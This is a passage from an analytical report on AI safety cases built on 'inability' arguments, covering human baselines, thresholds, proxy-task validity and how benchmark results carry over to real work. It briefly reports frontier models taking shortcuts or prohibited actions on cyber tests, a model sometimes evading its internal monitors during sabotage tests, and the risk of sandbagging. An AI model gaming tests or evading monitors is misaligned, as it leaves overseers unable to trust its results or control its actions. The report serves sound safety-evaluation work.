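4. Fix the threshold before testing the model, and require the upper end of the model's interval to fall below it.

If 16 of 20 people succeed, the lower end of the confidence interval for the human success rate is 56%. Subtracting a margin of 10 points gives a threshold of 46%. A model that succeeds in 20 of 50 attempts scores 40%, but the upper end of its interval is 55%, which is above the threshold, so the developer cannot claim inability. A model that succeeds in 10 of 50 has an upper end of 34%, which is clearly below the threshold. A developer might defend a less cautious rule or a different margin, but a reviewer could see where each number came from and challenge it.

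If a threshold is arbitrary, a reviewer has no justification to challenge. Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 50% for situational awareness, but people who have the ability would score only 30% because the tasks are awkward. A model could outperform those people and still count as lacking the ability. DeepMind's admittedly arbitrary thresholds mattered less, because the choice could affect the verdict on only three evaluations. Gemini 2.5 Pro never succeeded on the others, so almost any threshold would have given the same verdict.

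A threshold based on real data can still be wrong for a safety case. For seven long research tasks, Kwa and colleagues counted a model as successful if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. This is a sensible way to measure progress, but if about half of those people scored below the average, a model could fail and still be as good as many of them. The people also had access to AI tools, which may have raised the threshold further.

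When a developer cannot test people, for example because export controls restrict who may see the questions, McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking a panel of specialists to set the threshold. In their invented example, eight biosecurity experts agree over three rounds that a score of 45% to 65% would be moderately concerning and anything higher would be highly concerning. A threshold set this way is better than an unexplained number because the experts can give reasons for it, but they would be predicting what a score means without having seen anyone take the test.

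Another option is to compare the model with a more capable one already in use. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this can have a ratcheting effect, in which each new model may look acceptable compared with the last while the absolute level of ability becomes dangerous.

### When models outperform the available experts

If a model scores above the best experts a developer can find, the claim that it is worse than them is false, and a better baseline will not change that. The model might still be unable to cause the harm, since real attacks may be harder than the tasks, but the test is no longer evidence of that. The developer could look for harder tasks or a stronger comparison group, such as a team of specialists with several weeks to work. Otherwise it would have to drop the inability argument and rely on safeguards or on evidence that the model can be trusted.

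McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to omit a human baseline if weaker models have already scored well above experts. This is fair as a reporting rule, since another comparison would add little, but in such cases the test can no longer support a claim of inability.

Harder tasks are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

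Even accurate human completion times would predict a task's difficulty for AI better in some ranges than in others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rises steadily above that range. A developer therefore can't assume that a task which takes people ten times as long is correspondingly harder for a model.

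METR said in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that models had nearly saturated the larger suite. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was marking all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. An inability argument depends on the upper end of such an interval, so a developer relying on the Opus 4.6 result would have to show that a model able to do 66-hour tasks would still be safe.

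## Why a proxy task can stand for a real-world capability

A sound test record and a good human baseline can establish that a model is worse than an apprentice hacker at a set of test tasks. But a safety case needs a claim about attacks on real companies or power stations, which evaluators can't let a model try. The safety case therefore needs a substitution step, with a reason why the test tasks can stand in for real attacks.

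### Which way the inference runs

To argue that a model lacks an ability because it fails a proxy task, a developer has to show that any model able to do the real task would pass the proxy. So the proxy must be no harder than the real task, and it must test something the real task requires. For example, someone who can't swim a length of a pool can't swim the English Channel. Juggling is also easier than swimming the Channel, but someone who can't juggle might still manage the crossing because it doesn't require juggling.

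To argue that a model *has* an ability, success on the proxy must carry over to the real task. A proxy that works for arguing that a model lacks an ability can be useless here. For example, anyone who can swim the Channel can swim one length of a pool, but so can many people who couldn't swim the Channel.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has the same problem with its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. Its earlier ranges represent small company networks that the model already has access to. The institute says these ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. These conditions suit an inability argument, because a model that can't get through an undefended network would presumably also fail if the network were defended. Success on these ranges is much weaker evidence about real-world attacks. Anthropic's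 Claude Mythos Preview completed one of them, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, but that alone doesn't show that it could beat a company with a security team.

A harder range gives better evidence when a model succeeds than when it fails. UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, which is good evidence that they can attack well-protected networks. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. That failure does not show that Sol is harmless, because an attacker can choose a weaker target. GPT-5.5, an even older model, completed The Last Ones, an easier range, in 3 of 10 attempts.

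Which faults in a test matter also depends on whether the developer is arguing that a model has a capability or lacks it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) argues that GPT-6 Astra has dangerous hacking abilities. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into training. It had to rule out that Astra was recalling answers, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra far outperformed Sol on it, and in the process found and used two flaws that were not publicly known. A developer arguing from a low score would have needed the second test much less, because leaked answers seldom make a model look weaker.

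### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced this problem in testing intelligence and personality, because nobody can observe either directly. They call the degree to which a test measures what it is intended to measure its construct validity. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) follows the psychologist Samuel Messick, who applied validity to the inferences people draw from a score rather than to the test itself. By this standard, The Last Ones can be valid for showing that a model is weak but not for showing that it is dangerous.

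Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels of measurement: a background concept, a systematized concept (a precise version of it), a measurement instrument, and the individual measurements. They observe that AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. "Hacking ability" is a background concept. A precise version might be "the ability to find and exploit an unknown flaw in a water company's control software within three weeks". A reviewer can compare the test tasks with the precise version and notice, for example, that none involves control software. The developer therefore needs to make the concept precise (a concretion, in CAE terms) before arguing that the test tasks can stand for it (a substitution).

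Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well the authors of language-model benchmarks handle such questions. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search, a screening by a language model and a manual check reduced these to 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, which 29 experts then read and coded. Nearly every article had a weakness in at least one area:

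- 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to.
- 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The comparison with a more realistic setting comes closest to what a safety case needs, but more than two-thirds of the articles lacked one. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which probably include many tests of dangerous capabilities.

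Some of the flaws that Bean and colleagues describe would ruin a claim that a model has an ability but barely affect a claim that it lacks one. In one of their examples, a benchmark uses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will do with larger numbers. But a model that fails with the easy numbers would be unlikely to do better with harder ones.

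Extra demands are the bigger danger for an inability argument. Bean and colleagues point out that a test may require skills it isn't meant to measure, such as following complicated instructions or producing a strict output format, and they recommend testing those skills separately. This would help with DeepMind's stealth tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* treats the proxy's validity as a separate question from the model's score, and one doubt it raises is that poor planning might explain the low scores. DeepMind could rerun the customer-support task without the checks for rule-breaking. If the model did well only without the checks, the need for stealth would explain the difference. If it did badly both times, the test would have shown little about stealth.

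### Matching the steps of an attack

One way to justify a proxy task is to list the steps an attacker must take and test the model on one or more of them. This suits an inability argument particularly well, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails. If a model has at most a 1% chance of completing a step that every route requires, and nobody else can do that step for it, its chance of completing the whole attack is also at most 1%.

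An ability argument needs much more, because the model must complete all the steps in sequence. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a range with 32 steps. A model that completed each step 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete all 32 only about 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). Tests of single skills can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, reports that the model averaged 100% on separate challenges in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but 52% on evasion, and that it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

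This kind of inability argument is weakest in its claim that a step is necessary. An attacker may find a route that skips the step, do it personally, or pay someone else to do it. The people who list the routes can also miss some. On Zero Energy, the models found attack paths that the UK AI Security Institute had not intentionally included. Goemans and colleagues add that governments may keep some attack methods secret for national security. They suggest that a developer could ask the national cybersecurity agency to check its list, but an outside reader would then have to trust the agency's answer.

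### Starting with the easiest version

Evaluators can't practically test a model on every possible attack. But if attacks can be ranked by difficulty, they can test the easiest one that would do unacceptable harm and infer that a model that fails at it would also fail at the harder ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* relies on this reasoning. The inference runs in the right direction because the proxy is easier than most of the attacks it stands for.

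The argument depends on ranking tasks by how hard they are for AI models, and people may not be able to guess that ranking. Models completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a company network before its 7-step attack on an industrial control system, Cooling Tower, even though the first has more steps and so looks harder. The institute reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both, solving the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Evaluators who had tested only the shorter attack, assuming it was easier, would have underestimated the earlier models.

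How hard a task is for people doesn't reliably predict how hard it is for AI systems either. Fithian found that tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. A model could fail a task that a novice finds easy, perhaps because the task involves an awkward graphical interface, and still do something that most professionals can't.

Developers can check an ordering of tasks by difficulty against results from earlier models. The ordering has some support if nearly every model that solved a harder task also solved the easier one. If a third of those models failed the easier task, a new model's failure on it is a poor reason to skip the harder one. Even a well-supported ordering could be wrong for a new model trained differently, so it's worth testing the model on a few harder tasks even if it fails the easier ones.

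### Measured correlation

Evidence that test scores track real outcomes would seem to settle the matter, but an ordinary correlation has no direction. Suppose 40 AI agents attempt a real task and 20 succeed. All 40 also take two tests, one easy and one hard:

| Test | Agents that failed the test | Of these, succeeded at the real task | Agents that passed the test | Of these, succeeded at the real task |
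|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 1 (10%) | 30 | 19 (63%) |
| Hard | 30 | 11 (37%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |

Both tests have the same correlation with the real task, about 0.46. But failing the easy test is decent evidence of inability, while more than a third of the agents that failed the hard test could do the real task. Because the correlation doesn't show this difference, a developer making an inability argument should report how many of the agents that failed the test could do the real task.

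For dangerous capabilities, real outcomes are scarce, but evaluators can sometimes check part of the link between a test score and a real outcome. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes tests in which models write protocols (step-by-step instructions) for biology experiments. A grading model scores each protocol out of 10, and a score below 5 means that it lacks something essential. The institute then had selected protocols tried in a laboratory, which confirmed that they were feasible. This is better evidence than most tests have, and it supports the claim that high-scoring protocols work. To support an inability argument, someone would also have to try *low*-scoring protocols and confirm that they fail, because a skilled person might notice what is missing and add it.

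Developers who lack data on real outcomes may compare tests with one another. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight benchmarks that were saturated or sensitive to formatting, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Two benchmarks of the same ability should agree with each other more than either agrees with a benchmark of something else. But for abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks with different labels often agreed about as well as benchmarks with the same label.

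One explanation is that a single general ability drives most scores. Desai and colleagues did not control for this ability, and their open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so larger models may have done better at nearly everything. If a stealth test ranks models the same way a reasoning test does, a low stealth score used in an inability argument may mean only that the model is weak in general, and the next generation of models could quickly improve at stealth without being trained in it.

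Agreement between tests can also come from their format. In Desai and colleagues' analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). So a developer shouldn't count two hacking tests that agree as independent support if both use the same kind of puzzle and grader. The analysis left out multi-turn tasks, so its figures may not hold for long hacking tasks.

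### Expert judgement and advance predictions

Experts can judge some features of a proxy task well, such as whether a simulated network follows normal security practice or whether an intruder could avoid a particular step, which a professional penetration tester would know. For an inability argument, evaluators should ask experts how someone might carry out the attack without being able to do the test task. Asking whether the task is "relevant" is less useful, because a task can be highly relevant and still much harder than the real attack.

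Experts are less reliable when they predict what a model's failure means, because their experience is mostly with people. They know which skills tend to go together in human hackers, but a model's skills can be distributed quite differently. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had perfect scores on exploitation and middling scores on evasion.

Predictions are one way to check such judgements. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing how accurately people can forecast a model's results under conditions nobody has tried yet. A developer could write down which new tasks they expect a model to fail, based only on its proxy scores, and then run those tasks. Because the forecast can turn out wrong, it is a better test than an explanation given afterwards, which can usually be made to fit the results.

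Recent forecasts have underestimated AI hacking ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two new models then significantly outperformed that trend too. The institute also spent five months designing, building and securing a cyber range called Zero Energy with a security firm. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

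GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on Irregular's network attack challenges, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. On Zero Energy, Sol never succeeded, while Astra succeeded in every completed run. That jump would have been hard to predict from the single-skill scores. These results are a reason to distrust confident predictions about the next model based on a test result, though they don't directly test whether a model that fails a proxy task would also fail a real attack.

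A record of correct predictions is good evidence for a proxy only if it includes a fair number of predictions and the outcomes were uncertain. Even if a developer correctly predicts 20 failures on new tasks, the 95% upper bound on how often such predictions are wrong is about 14%. And if every model fails every new task, someone who ignored the proxy and always predicted failure would also have a perfect record. Evaluators should include tasks that some models pass, so that predictions based on the proxy could turn out to be wrong.

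### The 2024 hacking template

The hacking template by Goemans and colleagues combines several of these methods. They wrote it in 2024 as a proof of concept, to make explicit the argument developers were already making informally when they cited capability evaluations. An inability argument was plausible then because, according to the UK AI Security Institute, models in early 2024 completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks.

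The template starts from the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down to a test score:

| Step | Claims | Side claim | Support for the side claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the risk | No unacceptable risk from conventional attacks (C2.1) or from novel ones (C2.2) | These are the only kinds of attack (C2.x). | Assumed, as true by definition |
| Choose risk models | The system gives no uplift in each scenario, such as a technical non-expert attacking critical national infrastructure (C3.1). | The scenarios are the right ones (C3.x). | Outside research or review |
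| Choose proxy tasks | The system stays below a threshold at discovering flaws (C4.1) and at exploiting them (C4.2). | The tasks and thresholds are adequate (C4.x). | The claims in the next row |
| Defend the proxies | The tasks (C5.1) and the thresholds (C5.2) are each adequate. | Nothing else about the proxies matters (C5.x). | Assumed |
| Choose test set-ups | The system stays below the threshold in each set-up, such as working alone or helping a person (C6.1 onwards). | The set-ups cover the scenario (C6.x). | Expert input |
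| Run the tests | The system did not beat the apprentice baseline (C7.1). | The evaluators elicited its full ability (C7.x). | Claims about effort and sandbagging, plus an assumption that nothing else could hide ability |

The first division is sound, since an attack is either conventional or not. But no test supports the claim about novel attacks, because evaluators can't write tasks for attacks nobody has thought of. The template instead relies on monitoring after release, a policy for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. These are safeguards, so this branch isn't an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm might happen faster than anyone can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer that releases a model's weights can't effectively withdraw it, because other people will have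 copies.

A risk model in the template specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The system must not raise this person to the level of an apprentice, defined as someone with one to three years' professional experience in cybersecurity. Developers should cover at least the easiest scenarios that would be unacceptable.

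The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden string (the "flag"), usually by exploiting a flaw in a system. They are popular because they are simple to grade by checking whether the model has the string. But a captured flag doesn't always prove skill. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one set of tests sometimes used shortcuts or prohibited actions.

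The wording of node C4.x is preferable to the definition of proxy tasks that Goemans and colleagues give elsewhere, because its inference runs in the right direction. C4.x requires that a model's failure to beat the threshold imply that the scenario is of no concern. The definition requires only that performance on the proxy task be correlated with the real capability, and Goemans and colleagues accept tasks that strongly predict success. A developer could satisfy that definition with the hard test from the table of 40 agents, even though more than a third of the agents that fail the test have the real capability.

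The same node refers to failure in "either task suite", which seems to mean that a low score on discovery or on exploitation would be enough. That would be right if every attacker needed the model's help with both, but an intruder can look up a published flaw that the target hasn't fixed and then need help only with exploiting it. A developer should have to show low scores on both suites, or explain why an attacker couldn't get help from another source with the step the model can't do.

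C5.x deserves the most attention of the claims that the template leaves as assumptions. The template includes checks on the choice of tasks and the thresholds, but not on whether any other feature of the proxies could make them misleading. One such feature is the choice of target. A capture-the-flag task gives the model one system to attack, while a criminal can scan thousands and pick the weakest. A model that solves 1 task in 100 looks harmless on the test but might be quite useful to a criminal who can choose among that many systems.

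Goemans and colleagues also warn that evaluators may choose tasks the system does badly on, perhaps under commercial pressure to release it. This can happen even when evaluators act in good faith. Suppose they write 100 tasks and the current model solves 60. They drop those 60 as too easy, which is a normal way to keep a benchmark challenging. The model then scores close to zero on the remaining 40, although its ability hasn't changed. Outside validation of the tasks, as suggested in the template, would help if the validators could see which tasks were dropped. Developers could also fix the set of tasks before testing the model, or draw it at random from a larger pool. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling.

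### Why its conclusion fails for the leading models of 2026

The template's conclusion is false for the most capable models now in use. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. This already made an inability argument unavailable, because the developer must be able to rule the ability out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release in September, confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction.

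The results on Zero Energy are consistent with this. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, and Constantin gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The template's technical non-expert, with $1,000 and several weeks, could pay for five such runs. It would be very hard to argue that a system like this gives a data analyst no uplift, although Zero Energy simulates a company network, not a power station, and a beginner might struggle to set up the software that runs the model.

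The institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so they don't show what an ordinary customer could do. This is the correct condition for the template, because an inability argument has to hold even without safeguards. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, but this doesn't support the inability argument. The template depends on the *easiest* unacceptable scenario, and failure on the hardest targets doesn't show that the model would fail in that one.

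This is consistent with what the template's supporters said at the time. The UK AI Security Institute considered the template a good argument only for systems with low enough capabilities, and warned that confidence should fall as scores approached the threshold. Near the threshold, small doubts about the tasks, the threshold itself or sandbagging are enough to change the conclusion.

Developers can still use the template for weaker models if they update the baselines and tasks. They should also check the definitions, because the *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses "apprentice" for someone with less than a year's experience, while the template requires at least one year. A result based on one definition may not apply under the other.

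The structure is still useful for stronger models, whose safety cases have to rely on safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on that basis and reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute noted that arguments from safeguards usually contain inability claims. For example, monitoring protects people only if the model can't evade the monitor. A developer could use the template to set out that claim, with a sabotage scenario, proxy tasks no harder than real evasion, a threshold and a result. For Astra, the claim would already face a rebutting defeater, because OpenAI found that the model could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

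## How well test results have carried over to real work

A few studies have compared AI test results with performance on something closer to real work. Most cover ordinary jobs, such as fixing software or analysing data, because researchers can't let a model commit real crimes to check the results of a hacking test. These studies still give some idea of how much tests can overstate or understate real performance.

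The gap has two parts. Some attempts pass the test but would fail in practice, and some fail the test but would work in practice. Suppose a share t of attempts pass. If a share a of those passes would fail in practice, and a share b of the failures would work in practice, the real success rate is:

R = t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b

When a is large, the test overstates what the model can do. This is a problem for a company that wants to rely on the model, but it doesn't weaken an inability argument. Only b can weaken that argument, because it counts successes that the test missed.

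### Software fixes that pass the tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates both shares for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software faults that OpenAI later audited. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) Four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 fixes for 95 of the 500 tasks. Five AI models wrote the fixes, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each fix.

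Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 points below the pass rate on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others were just badly written.

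METR's error bars understate the uncertainty in the adjustment because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 fixes, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 53% to 81%, so the model that scored 50% could have scored from 42% to 64%. The tasks are also small, and the human fixes in the sample changed about 17 lines of code on average. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes the benchmark as mainly a test of simple bugs in well-known projects. METR points out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, so the study doesn't show that they were unable to write acceptable code.

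A safety case about hacking would need a different standard from the maintainers'. A criminal doesn't care whether an attack program is tidy, so rejections for poor style should not count towards *a*. The gap would then be smaller than 24 points, perhaps much smaller.

### Fixes that fail the tests

The maintainers also reviewed 31 AI-written fixes that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 tasks. On one task, the tests had rejected a valid fix. This gives an estimate of 3.7% for b, but with so few tasks the 95% interval reaches about 19%.

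METR treated b as zero in its main analysis because it considered b small, partly because people had screened the benchmark for tests that would reject valid fixes. OpenAI's audit makes that reason less convincing, since it found many overly strict tests. Both findings can be right because OpenAI looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing and asked whether the tests *could* reject a correct fix, while METR looked at particular failed fixes, most of which were wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests can be too strict because the project's developers wrote them to check one specific change, not to recognise every correct solution.

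Even a small b matters when scores are low. Here is the real success rate for several test scores, taking a as 50%:

| Pass rate on the test | Real success rate if b is 3.7% | Real success rate if b is 19% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 38% |
| 20% | 13% | 25% |
| 5% | 6% | 21% |
| 0% | 4% | 19% |

The same test overstates the ability of a model that scores 60% and slightly understates that of a model that scores 5%. Developers base inability arguments on low scores, so they can't rely on the general finding that benchmarks overstate what AI models can do.

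The table assumes that b is the same for every model, which is unlikely. A weak model's failed attempts would probably work in practice less often than a strong model's, so its b should be lower. The best solution is for a developer to measure b on its own test by having specialists judge which attempts in a random sample of failures would have worked in practice. If they reviewed 59 failures and found that none would have worked, the developer could say with 95% confidence that b is below 5% (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05).

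### Benchmark scores and office work

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, which Epoch graded by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In the October round, which covered six models and 11 tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

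Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean the models are two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because the requirements they met may be the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. It could not have made this mistake on a benchmark with a ready-made set-up, where the token budget is already chosen.

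In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

Developers may find it convenient to argue that if a new model is about as capable overall as one they have already tested, the old safety results should carry over. DeepMind argued this way when it applied results from an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro to the final one. The argument is more plausible for two versions of one model than for two companies' models, but models that tie on a general capability index can still differ greatly on particular tasks, and their relative strength can vary by field. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra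 leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but behind it on software.

The 17-point gap should not be taken as a general measure of which model is better at real work, either. In a round of 11 tasks, a single task on which one model scores 100% and the other scores zero shifts the average gap by 9 points. A different set of tasks can also reverse the order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. A developer who wants to apply one model's safety results to another should therefore compare the two models on tasks that resemble the harm.

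How strictly evaluators grade real work also affects the direction of the gap. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* covers AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from multi-week projects built from emails, chat messages and data files. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. An employer might reasonably insist on all of them, but an attack can succeed with an incomplete plan and messy notes, so a 3% score on a similar test of attack planning would be weak evidence that a model can't plan an attack.

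### Hacking challenges and harder targets

Results on hacking tests have differed in a similar way. GPT-5.6 Sol did very well on Irregular's separate challenges but never solved the well-defended Zero Energy network.

Real software varies too much to conclude that models do worse on it than on tests. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, a browser used by hundreds of millions of people, for about $1,000 each. A few weeks earlier, Mantell and Stewart had reported that the best open-weight model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months before. A model can trail the leading models on a benchmark and still be able to attack widely used software.

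### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on a single try, but some real tasks require it to succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference with 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Eighteen models answered each question six times, without search or other tools.

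If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those six answers, drawn at random, are all correct is C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4), where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. A model that is right five times out of six (83%) has only a 33% chance of getting all four right (5 ÷ 15). Multiplying these chances for the four variants in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

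The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure of consistency. Small differences between models on single tries were larger on consistency. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly on 97.8% of single tries. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It did so in 92.4%, because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Multiplying a model's single-try score is therefore not enough to estimate its success rate on a long task.

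These results don't show that models are less reliable than people. Four people answered one question from each family, and individually they were right 90.8% of the time. All four were right on only 86 of the 136 questions (63%), even though Kelly and colleagues had already removed every question that fewer than three of them could answer. No one was asked the same question repeatedly, so the models' consistency can't be compared with people's.

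Whether inconsistency makes a model safer depends on what happens after it fails. A model that must hide its actions from a monitor for months may be caught at its first slip, so a low consistency score would be relevant evidence that it can't do so. If a criminal can rerun the model until something works, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success. When one right answer out of the 16 in a family counted as success, 16 of the 18 models averaged at least 99.3% across the families, and the lowest average was 98.5%.

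### Trials of people with and without AI

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people, which a test of the model working alone doesn't show. Researchers randomly decide who gets AI help, or which tasks people may use it on, and compare the results.

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on projects they knew well. When they could use AI, their tasks took 19% longer. METR found this surprising, partly because the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. It later suggested that the slowdown was slightly less puzzling given that code can pass tests without satisfying a maintainer.

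This trial is poor evidence that a benchmark score can be high while uplift is zero, because its participants were experts working on familiar code, who had the least to gain. The attacker in the hacking template by Goemans and colleagues is a technical non-expert facing an unfamiliar system. Outside contractors took many times as long as METR's own staff to fix the same faults, so there is a lot of room to help people who don't know a system. A trial for a safety case would have to recruit people like the attacker in the claim.

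The trial would also have to be large. Suppose a developer recruits 60 beginners for a laboratory biology task, and gives 30 of them an AI model and the other 30 only ordinary internet access. Three people in each group succeed. The measured uplift is zero, but the 95% interval extends about 15 percentage points either way, so the model might have raised the success rate from 10% to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, the developer would need about 200 people in each group. A safety case needs a result that more or less rules out dangerous uplift, which is a much stronger finding than "no significant uplift".

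Uplift trials can also understate the danger because participants may be new to the AI model and use it badly, while a determined attacker would have weeks to learn. A developer could train the participants first, or report separately on those who used the model most skilfully, although that group would no longer be a random sample.

### The model tested and the system deployed

A company rarely deploys a model on its own. The model runs inside a larger system, which may give it information and abilities that it lacked during the test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* sets out a model of such a system with 11 components in four layers, because DeepMind had not published one:

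| Layer | Components | What it may add to the bare model |
|---|---|---|
| Human governance | The person who sets the task, and the reviewer who can approve or stop it | Background knowledge, and feedback that helps the model correct mistakes |
| Orchestration | Agent software, assembly of prompts and context, and memory | Plans broken into steps, relevant documents, and notes from earlier sessions |
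| Inference | The language model itself | The abilities that the tests try to measure |
| Control and execution | Access rules, a gateway to tools, monitors, logs, and incident response | Tools and permissions, though monitors and access rules also restrict what it can do |

DeepMind gave the model some supporting software, so the reviewers' claim that DeepMind tested only the language model is a little unfair. But the tests did not reproduce the memory, internal documents and permissions that a model might have when working inside Google, and DeepMind's paper doesn't say which of these the deployed model would have.

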